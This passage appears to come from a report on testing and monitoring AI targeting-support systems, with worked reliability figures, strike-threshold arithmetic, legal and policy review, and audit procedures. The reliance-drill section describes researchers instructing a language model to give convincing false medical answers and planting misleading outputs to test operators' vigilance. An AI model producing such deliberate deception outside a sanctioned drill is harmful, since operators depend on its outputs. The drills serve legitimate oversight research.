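The timing of the defence affected the score far more than the timing of the attack. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending them too early or too many at once. After bad results, many players kept the same approach to defence and delayed their attacks instead, although attack timing had less to do with their losses.

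Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. That is plausible, but they infer blame from what players did. A player might have delayed an attack to keep aircraft in reserve. They also used poorly trained advisers only in the easiest games, so the study can't separate the effect of bad advice from that of an easy opponent. The study had 26 participants, all video-game players, so it is better evidence that this mistake can happen than of how common it is.

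A staff that made the same mistake might stop using an accurate map tool after a failed raid and keep using the forecasting tool that had caused the failure. An evaluator can check for this by recording how much the staff relies on each tool and comparing changes in that reliance with the tool's errors. A review after the operation that shows which outputs were right would give users a better basis for deciding how much to rely on each tool.

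People's early experience with an AI can also distort how much they rely on it. Parakh and Feigh cite earlier research in which people who first saw a correct AI suggestion relied on the AI more than people who first saw a wrong one. Evaluators should therefore vary the order of cases between participants.

### Whether greater reliability makes users less careful

Pfaff's point that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable rests on the idea that people stop checking software that is nearly always right. Some evidence supports this idea. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

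But people who check less may still get better results, because the software gives them fewer errors to catch. Here are two invented systems, each producing 100 outputs for yes-or-no questions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 80 | 95 |
| Right outputs that users accept | 74 | 94 |
| Wrong outputs that users reject | 16 of 20 | 1 of 5 |
| Joint accuracy | 90% | 95% |

B is the better system even though its users catch only a fifth of its errors, while A's users catch four-fifths. Even if A's users caught all 20 of its errors, they would still wrongly reject enough correct answers to hold joint accuracy to 94%. The harm from inattention is also limited. If nobody checks a system that is wrong 2% of the time, 2% of the final answers are wrong. That system can be worse than its predecessor only if the predecessor and its users together were wrong less than 2% of the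 time.

The argument becomes much stronger when conditions change. If both systems dropped to 60% accuracy in snow and users kept accepting and rejecting outputs at the same rates, joint accuracy would be about 87% for A and 67% for B. If snow made up more than a fifth of the unit's work, A would be the better system overall. B would do worse in snow because its users would keep accepting its outputs, a habit they had learned in conditions where it was sensible.

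A test in which the system performs equally well throughout would miss this danger. The evaluator should let users get used to the system and then introduce a failure. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied this first failure after a run of correct outputs. They distinguished wrong advice from missing advice, because accepting a false label is a different mistake from overlooking a target when the software raised no alarm. The West Point experiment tested only wrong advice.

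Each participant can experience only one first failure, so this test needs many participants. If 12 of 20 operators miss the failure, the true share who would miss it could be from 36% to 81%.

Units can try to keep users attentive. Kahn and colleagues, citing Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), report that the most effective designs encourage people to question outputs and verify them independently. Such checks take time, and operators who catch most errors in a quiet exercise may catch very few when many outputs are waiting for review. The evaluator should therefore run the joint test at the pace the unit expects in wartime.

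## Reporting reliability and deciding whether to use a system

Testing may produce hundreds of pages of error rates, reliability diagrams and degradation curves, but a commander deciding at short notice whether a unit may use the system will probably read one page. The evaluator has to state on that page what the system can do, where it fails and which uses the evidence supports.

### A one-page reliability statement

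Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, suggest that commanders ask how well defined the system's scope is, whether the training data support its conclusions, and how the operator and the machine perform as a single system. They are more comfortable with narrow tools, such as a program that works out what a sniper could see from a given spot, because developers can test them more easily. They worry about chatbots presented as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because users are likely to use them for tasks on which nobody has tested them.

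A commander also needs numbers, such as those in the statement below for a hypothetical detector. Testers filmed 400 vehicles in clear weather and 200 in haze. Half the vehicles in each group were military.

| Entry | Vehicle detector, version 3.2 |
|---|---|
| Task | Mark parked military vehicles in drone video. The software does not judge who is in a vehicle or what they intend. |
| Test | 14 to 25 September 2026, three sites, 600 vehicles. Staff recorded what stood where. |
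| Tested envelope | Daylight, open ground, clear or hazy, up to 3 km |
| Errors in clear weather | Of 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them military: 46 found, 4 missed, about 29 civilian vehicles marked |
| Errors in haze | Of the same 1,000: about 38 found, 12 missed, 76 civilian vehicles marked |
| Worst confusion | Marked 2 of 10 ambulances as military |
| Confidence scores | Too high for this district. In clear weather, about 74% of marks that score 90% or more are right (range 49% to 93%). |
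| Known failure | Found only 6 of 20 vehicles under camouflage nets in clear weather |
| With analysts | In clear weather, at three minutes a mark, they removed half of the false marks and 2 of the 46 correct ones |
| Not tested | Night, snow, forest, moving vehicles, decoys |
| Recommended use | Choosing where to send a drone for a second look |
| Do not use | As the only basis for a strike, or to declare a road clear |
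| Expires | 31 December 2026, or when anyone changes the software |

The statement gives error counts for the district where the unit will work. In the clear-weather test, the detector marked 184 of the 200 military vehicles and 6 of the 200 civilian ones, so 97% of its marks were correct. Only 5% of the district's vehicles are military. At the same error rates, for every 1,000 vehicles there, the detector would mark 46 of the 50 military ones and about 29 of the 950 civilian ones, so 62% of its marks would be correct. In haze, 33% would be. Someone other than the supplier should write the statement, because a supplier would be tempted to report the 97% instead.

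The confidence entry needs the same adjustment. The system gave marks with a score of 90% or more to 160 of the 200 military vehicles and 3 of the 200 civilian ones. In the district, that means 40 correct marks and about 14 false ones per 1,000 vehicles, so about 74% of the marks would be right. But three false marks are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3%. At 4.3%, only about half of the marks would be right, and a commander who saw only the 74% would not know this was possible.

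The entry on nets is more important than its position in the table implies. In clear weather, the detector missed 16 military vehicles, 14 of which were under nets. If the enemy covers all its vehicles with nets, the detector will find about 30% of them instead of 92%.

### Showing confidence to the user

Many users will never see the statement, but they will see the scores on their screens. The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether such information helps. A description of the adviser's testing influenced West Point cadets but not young members of the public, and people underused the signal-detection aid even though it displayed how certain it was. The Mars landing experiment suggests that showing users the conditions as well as a percentage may help.

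In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, proposes that the software show its recommendation first and reveal its confidence score only after the analyst has recorded a judgement. The score could then not sway the analyst towards the software's answer. The idea is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece and reports no trial of it. The analyst would also still see the recommendation, which could be just as influential. Hiding that too would give a more independent judgement, but the analyst would have to search every image unaided.

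Talbert's other guardrails are easier to add. The officer who authorises a strike would state in one sentence why the target meets the criteria now. The software would make it as easy to question a target as to approve it, because approval becomes the default if approving takes one click and questioning takes five. He accepts that such steps may be impractical in missile defence, where a crew has only seconds to act.

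He also describes a problem that no confidence display can fix, which is that software showing one "best" target has already discarded the others, so the officer can't weigh them. In a training exercise, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras gave low priority to the video of a man who left by a side door with his head down. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. This is one participant's anecdote, but it shows why a display should also give access to what the software ranked low.

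A unit can compare displays by randomly assigning analysts to them. Suppose that, of 100 yes-or-no outputs, 80 are right. Without scores, analysts accept 70 of the right outputs and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. With scores, they accept 78 of the right outputs and 16 of the wrong ones. Joint accuracy is 82% either way. The scores have led analysts to accept more outputs, including twice as many wrong ones, without making them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

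### The probability above which acting costs less

Suppose an officer sees a marked vehicle and has to choose between striking it and holding back. Let p be the chance that it is military. For illustration, a wrongful strike counts as 20 units of harm and a missed chance to strike a military vehicle counts as 1. Striking then has an expected harm of 20 × (1 − p), and holding back has an expected harm of p. Striking does less harm on average when:

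20 × (1 − p) < p

20 < 21p

p > 20/21 = 95.2%

If a wrongful strike weighs w times as much as a missed chance, the threshold is w / (w + 1). For example, a weight of 200 gives a threshold of 99.5%.

The rule works only if the displayed score is close to p. Suppose 100 vehicles score 96% but only 74 are military, as the invented detector's results suggest. Striking them all does 26 × 20 = 520 units of harm, while striking none does 74.

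A high threshold also requires a lot of evidence. A tester needs 62 independent marks from a group, with no errors, to show with 95% confidence that more than 95.2% of that group's marks are right.

Officers often have the third option of looking again. Suppose a second drone pass would settle the question, and the delay counts as a loss of 0.2 units. Striking without the extra pass is then better only if 20 × (1 − p) is less than 0.2, so p must be above 99%. At 96%, the officer should send the drone, even though p is above the first threshold.

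A second source can also raise p. The detector's high-scoring marks are right 40 times for every 14 times they are wrong, or odds of 2.8 to 1, and the threshold of 95.2% requires odds of 20 to 1. Suppose a radar reports "military" for 90% of military vehicles and 10% of civilian ones, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's. If the radar also reports "military" for a vehicle the detector has marked, the odds rise ninefold to 25 to 1, or 96%. But if the true share of correct marks is 49%, the bottom of the range on the statement, the same radar report raises p only to 90%.

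### Objections to weighing a wrongful strike

Many people reject this kind of calculation altogether, because no number of successful strikes elsewhere can cancel the wrong done to a family killed by mistake. The weight of 20 is also arbitrary, and an official who wanted more strikes could choose 5. Even a rule that looks strict can permit many deaths, since 1,000 strikes at exactly the threshold would include about 48 wrongful ones. The ICRC objects on legal grounds that technical indicators can never replace human judgement about whether someone may lawfully be attacked.

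Anyone who strikes without complete certainty has already accepted some trade-off between wrongful strikes and missed chances. An officer willing to strike when 90% sure is treating a wrongful strike as at most nine times as bad as a missed chance. This is true whether or not anyone writes the number down, but writing it down lets other people challenge it.

A unit can accept both points by using the threshold only to rule out strikes. It would set aside any output below the threshold unless it got new evidence, and a person must still decide whether a strike based on an output above the threshold is lawful and wise.

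### What the law of armed conflict requires

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, fighters and civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target before attacking it. In case of doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a place normally used by civilians, such as a house or a school, is not serving a military purpose.

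None of these rules contains an accuracy figure. The Protocol doesn't define how much doubt is enough to stop an attack, and states read it differently. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the rule on people applies only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, so the rule on doubt does not bind it as treaty law. The ICRC, however, counts the duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Protocol.

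The ICRC concludes that relying on a single decision-support system's output to judge whether something is a lawful target is unlikely to satisfy the law, because commanders must assess information from all available sources. It also wants militaries to preserve enough time for people to deliberate, and notes that slowing down is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. But it accepts that a well-designed system can help commanders meet their duties by bringing more information together.

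Test results are still relevant to the legal question, although they can't settle it. How much verification is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. A commander who has read that two-thirds of the detector's marks in haze are wrong, and who could have sent a drone to check, will find it hard to argue that the mark alone was sufficient verification. Even when a target is identified correctly, the commander must still judge whether the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

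### Human performance as a standard

People also misidentify targets, so a commander might reasonably accept any system that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces. If the only alternative to a detector is a less accurate analyst, refusing the detector will lead to more deaths. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, set a much stricter standard at a conference covered in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). He said that in a future where AI determines what to hit, people must be confident that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Taken literally, this standard allows no errors. Human staff don't meet it, and no finite test could show that a system does.

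The human baseline is a more practical standard, but it is easy to set too low. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told the House Armed Services Committee that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's area from weeks to hours. A fair baseline for such a system is how accurate staff were when they had weeks. If a tester gives staff only hours, to match the software, they will make more mistakes than they used to and the software will look better than it is.

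The comparison needs enough cases as well. If a staff is right about 84% of 300 vehicles and the software is right about 88% of another 300, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of 5.5 points, so the software could be slightly worse than the staff.

A system with a lower error rate can also produce more errors if it nominates more targets. Suppose a staff nominates 100 targets a day and 4% are wrong, while software nominates 500 and 2% are wrong. Wrong nominations rise from 4 a day to 10. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the extra 400 targets needed to be struck.

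So the human baseline works best as a minimum. A system that does worse than the unit's own staff on the same task needs another justification, such as speed in missile defence. A system that does better must still meet the unit's limits on serious errors, and the commander must still follow the law.

### Five thousand targets a day

The number of outputs also determines how closely anyone can check them. According to Katrina Manson, whose figures GZERO Media published in May 2026, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before developers added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. She doesn't give the number of people who review them. Suppose there are 20 reviewers, each working 12 hours without a break:

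- Time available: 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes
- At 1,000 targets: 14.4 minutes each
- At 5,000 targets: 2.9 minutes each

That is slightly less than the three minutes per mark that analysts had with the invented detector, so even their modest results might not carry over. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. If the same 20 people covered three stages, they would have about 58 seconds per target at each stage.

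The real workload may be lighter, because 5,000 is the number of targets the system can process, and a staff need not examine or strike that many. Stanley also reported a fourfold rise in users, although he didn't specify how many of them review targets. A unit can still put its own numbers into the calculation. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, for example, 20 reviewers can handle 960 targets a day. Checking all 5,000 would take 105 reviewers, and a staff with fewer has to limit how many targets the software nominates.

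Witnesses raised a similar concern on 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, policy institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a company that builds these systems, so the hearing was better suited to raising the question of review time than to establishing how long reviewers get.

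### British and American policy

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence calls its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely. Part 1, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to every defence project that includes AI and lists decision support as an example. The American rules are split between the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies, and Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomy in weapons.

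| | JSP 936 Part 1 | NSPM-11 | Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers decision-support systems | Yes | Yes, in general terms | No, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways |
| Human role | "Meaningful human control", with involvement suited to the context | Commanders remain accountable | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| Next revision | Review at least every two years | Agencies update their own policies annually | Update due by 3 September 2026 |

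Under the British document, compliance depends on how a system does its job, not on a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. The ministry thinks most concepts could comply if developers follow the process. *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, adds that systems must perform reliably within their operational design domain and that teams must monitor them continuously. The preliminary guidance includes a template for a model card, a short standard description of a trained model. A model card is close to a reliability statement, but a card that describes only the model would leave out the databases, the users and the district.

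It is harder to judge how far British practice matches the policy. The ministry's cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet comply must understand the risk and plan how they will do so. Part 2, which contains the detailed guidance, was not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a training tool made with the defence laboratory Dstl.

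The American memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. The memorandum requires testing but gives no accuracy figure. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help keep reliability statements valid, since an unannounced update could make the test results out of date. Officials had until 3 October 2026 to submit standard test methods for review, though some may be classified.

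The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, but did not order it to extend the directive to decision-support systems. There was no public sign of the update by early October. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael had told senators in May that the policy "absolutely needs updating". His examples were mine-hunting machines and space-based interceptors, so an update focused on such systems could still leave out the software that nominates targets.

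A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports or materially influences decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. These decisions include planning, target development and the choice of weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". He argued that a conventional planning staff has checks and balances because many specialists take part, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI tool reached its plan. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender supported oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the tools improve. Congress had not settled the final bill by early October.

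Rosen and Anderson-Samways would go further than general guidelines. They want the directive to make a named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, require legal reviews of the software, and preserve readable records of the system's reasoning. The first requirement would be the simplest to check. Reasoning records are less certain to help, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. In their memo, they ask for traces that are "faithful" as well as readable.

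American targeting doctrine is moving towards more automation. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision approved in April 2026 envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This describes who gives approval, but a commander would also need to know how much time and evidence that person has.

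## Checking reliability after a system enters service

The reliability statement for the invented vehicle detector expires after about three months. By then a unit may have used the software on thousands of vehicles, far more than the 600 in the test. The unit's records are still a poor guide to how well the software works, though officers may assume otherwise. Staff mostly check the outputs they already doubt, and they often never learn whether the rest were correct.

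### How selective checking hides errors

In a hypothetical example, a system produces 1,000 outputs in a month. Users accept 900 and reject 100, and their unit later finds that 60 of the rejected outputs were wrong. If the unit counts only these known errors, it will report an error rate of 6%.

An auditor then picks 90 of the 900 accepted outputs at random, checks them against independent evidence and finds that 9 were wrong.

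- Estimated errors among accepted outputs: 9 / 90 × 900 = 90
- Known errors among rejected outputs: 60
- Estimated error rate: (90 + 60) / 1,000 = 15%

With only 9 errors in the sample, the true error rate among accepted outputs could be from about 5% to 18%, so the overall rate could be from 10% to 22%. Even the bottom of that range is well above 6%. The audit also shows that users caught only about 40% of the errors (60 of an estimated 150), which nobody could have learned from the rejected outputs alone.

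Selective checking can also make a system look worse than it is. Of the 100 outputs that the unit first investigated, 60 were wrong, so an officer who read only those case files might conclude that the software usually fails.

A change in the number of rejections is equally hard to interpret. If users reject only 50 outputs the following month, the software may have improved or the users may have stopped looking closely. Another random audit would help tell these apart, because the error rate among accepted outputs should fall in the first case and rise in the second.

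### When nobody learns the truth

After a strike, staff can often see whether the missile hit the building but not who was using the building. At Minab the missile apparently hit its intended target, so an assessment of the damage alone would have counted the strike as a success. If a commander decides not to strike, the unit may have no reason to look at the site again.

Auditors should report these unresolved cases separately. Suppose 9 of the 90 audited outputs were wrong, 66 were right and 15 could not be settled. Leaving out the 15 gives an error rate of 12% among accepted outputs, but this assumes that the unresolved cases resemble the others. If all 15 were right, the rate would be 10%, and if all 15 were wrong, it would be 27%. With the 60 known errors added, the overall estimate is between 15% and 30%, before allowing for sample size. Prompt audits leave fewer cases unresolved, because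 a drone can check on a parked lorry the same afternoon, but a week later the lorry will probably have moved.

Auditors need a separate sample to check for missed targets, and a simple random sample would contain too few of them. In clear weather, only about four of every 925 vehicles that the hypothetical detector leaves unmarked are military. Auditors can instead sample more heavily from vehicles that scored just below the cut-off and reweight the results, or have another team search a few randomly chosen areas completely.

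### Audits, logs and retests

Someone other than the system's users should choose the audit sample, using random numbers. The auditors should record their own answer before they see what the software reported or what the user decided. They also need a log of the information the software had at the time.

| What the log contains | What an evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The input, or a link to it | Run the same case through a later version |
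| Versions of the model and database, and the cut-off | Find out whether a change caused a run of errors |
| The output and its confidence score | Recheck calibration |
| The user's decision, the time taken and the reason for any override | Measure reliance and see whether checks are getting shorter |
| The truth, if an auditor established it | Add the case to the next test |

Users can override correct outputs, as they did in 40 of the 100 rejections in the example. If developers retrained the model by treating every accepted output as right and every rejected one as wrong, about 130 of the 1,000 labels would be false. These would be the 40 correct outputs that users rejected and the estimated 90 errors that they accepted.

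Browne and Bailey warn that an AI system that was ready at deployment can become "un-ready" because developers retrain it or its performance drifts. They want programmes to control versions, commission independent audits and give operators a way to report problems. They would also examine whether the contract leaves the military with a model it can't inspect or update.

A unit should retest after any change to the model, the database, the cut-off or the sensor. Suppose the old version of a model is right on 900 of 1,000 held-back cases and the new version on 910. The new version might have corrected 40 old errors and introduced 30 new ones. If an update were equally likely to fix a case or break one, 70 changed cases would split at least this unevenly about 28% of the time, so the gain may be due to chance. The unit should also examine each of the 30 new errors. If several of them involve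 ambulances, the update has made the system worse for targeting, even if it is more accurate overall.

Adding recently audited cases to the test set limits leakage from repeated testing and keeps the test closer to the unit's current work.

### Triggers for suspending use

The commander should decide in advance what would make the unit stop using the system, because the pressure to continue will be greatest during an operation. Reasonable triggers include:

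- an audit with more than a set number of errors;
- a single serious error, such as the nomination of a school;
- a change to the software that nobody has tested;
- a move outside the tested envelope;
- a failure of the log, or a missed audit.

The number of audit errors that triggers a suspension needs to be calculated. Suppose a unit tolerates an error rate of 10% among accepted outputs and audits 90 of these outputs each week. A system with an error rate of exactly 10% will average nine errors per audit. If the unit suspended use at ten errors, it would suspend this system by chance in 41% of weeks. With a threshold of 15, it would do so in only 3% of weeks, and if the true error rate rose to 20%, it would still have an 82% chance of suspending use in the first week.

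Suspension can be limited to some uses of the software. The unit could stop using the software's marks in strike requests but continue to use them to decide where to send a drone.

### Incident records

A weekly audit of 90 outputs will rarely include an unusual and dangerous error, so most of what a military learns about such errors will come from incident reports. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect the failures of these systems to include misidentified civilian targets and underestimates of the harm to people nearby. Someone who later reads "AI error, target cancelled" can't tell which of these happened. A useful report has enough detail to fill in an error profile, as in this invented example:

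| Entry | Vehicle detector, version 3.2 |
|---|---|
| Output | "Military", 91%, 4 November, 14:10 |
| Reference truth | Farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes, seen on a second drone pass at 14:25 |
| Kind | False alarm |
| Severity | Near miss: the strike request had reached the approving officer |
| Pattern | Third lorry with pipes in a month, all in haze |
| Suspected cause | No similar loads in the training images |
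| Detection | An analyst saw the lorry stop at a farm; the software gave no warning |

The form should cover near misses, such as the false report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, because near misses reveal the same faults as accidents but do less harm.

Incident reports can't replace audits, since people can only report the errors they notice. The number of reports also depends on how much the unit uses the system. Twelve incidents in 1,000 outputs is a rate of 1.2%, while 20 in 5,000 is 0.4%. Even the rate can rise just because staff have become more willing to report.

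### Reliance drills

Audits reveal how many errors users missed, but a unit may want to know how its users would respond to a particular error before it happens. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations deliberately impair an AI system's output and see whether users notice. The paper compares these drills to the fake scam emails companies send to their own employees.

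An investigator can alter the output by hand or instruct a language model to mislead the user. In one demonstration, researchers told GPT-4o Mini to answer a medical question falsely and as convincingly as possible. It named the wrong heart condition and gave a plausible explanation, although it usually answered correctly without the instruction.

In the proposal's military scenario, operators watch for hostile activity using software that analyses satellite data, intelligence reports and ground surveillance. During a drill, the software makes mistakes ranging from slightly overemphasising a harmless signal to errors that could get people killed. Operators should find these mistakes by comparing the software's conclusions with the other data, and investigators flag operators who don't report them, especially the obvious mistakes. If many operators fail in the same way, the military might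 introduce a checklist for reviewing the software's threat analyses.

Hunter and colleagues say that military drills of this kind must take place in a dedicated training environment, because a false threat warning could cause real harm. They suggest long sessions to reproduce the strain of staying alert. But operators who know they are in an exercise will probably watch more closely than on an ordinary night shift, so the drills may overstate how well they normally perform.

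Drills can also do harm. Users may become anxious about being tricked, start rejecting good advice or turn to unmonitored online AI tools. The researchers recommend a debriefing after each drill and, for military operators, information about mental health services. A unit must delete every planted error afterwards, or the drill could corrupt the database.

The paper defines over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the user would solve better alone, so an operator who fails a drill has not necessarily over-relied on the software. Suppose 18 of 40 operators accept a planted false alarm, and 8 of 40 similar operators make the same mistake from the raw data without the software. The software's advice accounts for about 10 of the 18 failures. The other eight operators would probably have been wrong anyway, and telling them to trust the software less would not help. An investigator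 therefore needs an unaided group for comparison. The planted errors should also resemble those in the unit's audits and incident records, since users may catch an invented mistake and still miss the ones the system makes.

The paper sets out a trial of the method but reports no results. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two planted errors, with feedback on how they handled the errors. If the third group then followed bad advice less often than the second, the drill would have worked. If its overall score fell, the students would probably have become too suspicious. The West Point experiment also gave people wrong advice at random, but it didn't test whether a drill made them more careful afterwards.

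### Responsible AI officers

CSET recommends that military units appoint responsible AI officers, modelled on existing safety programmes, to pass on new information about the systems, improve their unit's understanding of AI and report incidents to a higher authority. The officers would document users' mistakes as well as the software's flaws, just as the services already record other mishaps.

CSET also wants units to renew their certification regularly and share performance figures with data scientists and testers. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass an examination for their role.

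An organisation outside the unit should run the random audits, because an officer who reports to the unit's commander may hesitate to record an error that embarrasses that commander. This proposal would extend an American arrangement. In 2022 the Department of Defense told the organisations on its Responsible AI Working Council, a forum for resolving problems with the policy on responsible AI, to name officials who would put that policy into practice. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) describes the work of British officials with a similar title.

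### What the Government Accountability Office found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described how the Pentagon divides responsibility for AI in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated 14 October 2026. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, sets policy, and the services and agencies carry it out. CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust through testing, evaluation and monitoring.

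That division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the other seven during a restructuring. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four of the department's organisations reported problems during that gap that more collaboration could have eased. The council still had no charter, although the 2022 plan required one.

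GAO also surveyed ten of the department's organisations about one AI project each. Six had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The department's guidelines encourage such monitoring, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo and not a binding instruction.

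The other seven said that monitoring would take place, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). These were statements of intent made in the summer of 2025. GAO cautions that ten projects can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. The findings concern management, so they don't show that any of the ten systems is unreliable. GAO also found that the office responsible for promoting these checks had few staff for the work.

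GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. KJZZ reports that the department had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after publication. GAO's earlier request for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce is a better indication of the pace. The department submitted a plan in August 2024 but had provided nothing further by September 2025.

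### The military case against heavier checking

Checking takes money and staff time. Browne and Bailey accept that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or other test cases, which can delay its deployment. But they argue that the losses from a failure in combat could be far greater, and that simulation makes broad testing easier than it used to be.

Random audits in service also take less work than one may expect, because their precision depends mainly on how many outputs the auditors check and hardly at all on how many the system produces. If each check takes 15 minutes, auditing 90 outputs takes 22.5 hours whether the system produced 1,000 or 5,000. An audit needs more resources if it requires a new drone flight, and in wartime commanders will want those drones for other missions.

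The argument for speed has more support among Pentagon leaders. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper's claim that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds", an advantage that extra checks could reduce. According to KJZZ, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of CSET replied in Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because operators learn from good testing what a system can and can't do.

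Both positions are too general to settle how much checking a unit needs. Hegseth's comparison requires an estimate of how much harm the errors do, which nobody can make without measuring the errors. Daniels's reply omits the checks that do take time, such as a second look before a strike. Audits and logs mostly avoid the conflict between speed and checking because they don't delay individual decisions. But an audit after a strike can only prevent later mistakes, so it can't replace verifying the target beforehand.

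Secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing the results than to collecting them. An enemy who obtained a unit's incident records would know the conditions in which the unit's software fails. The military can restrict the records to auditors with the right clearance, but this leaves fewer auditors to choose from, some of whom may have worked on the system. Secrecy within the military is harder to work around, because an auditor with access to the target database may not have access to the intercepts that show an entry is wrong. Someone has to arrange that access before the audits begin.
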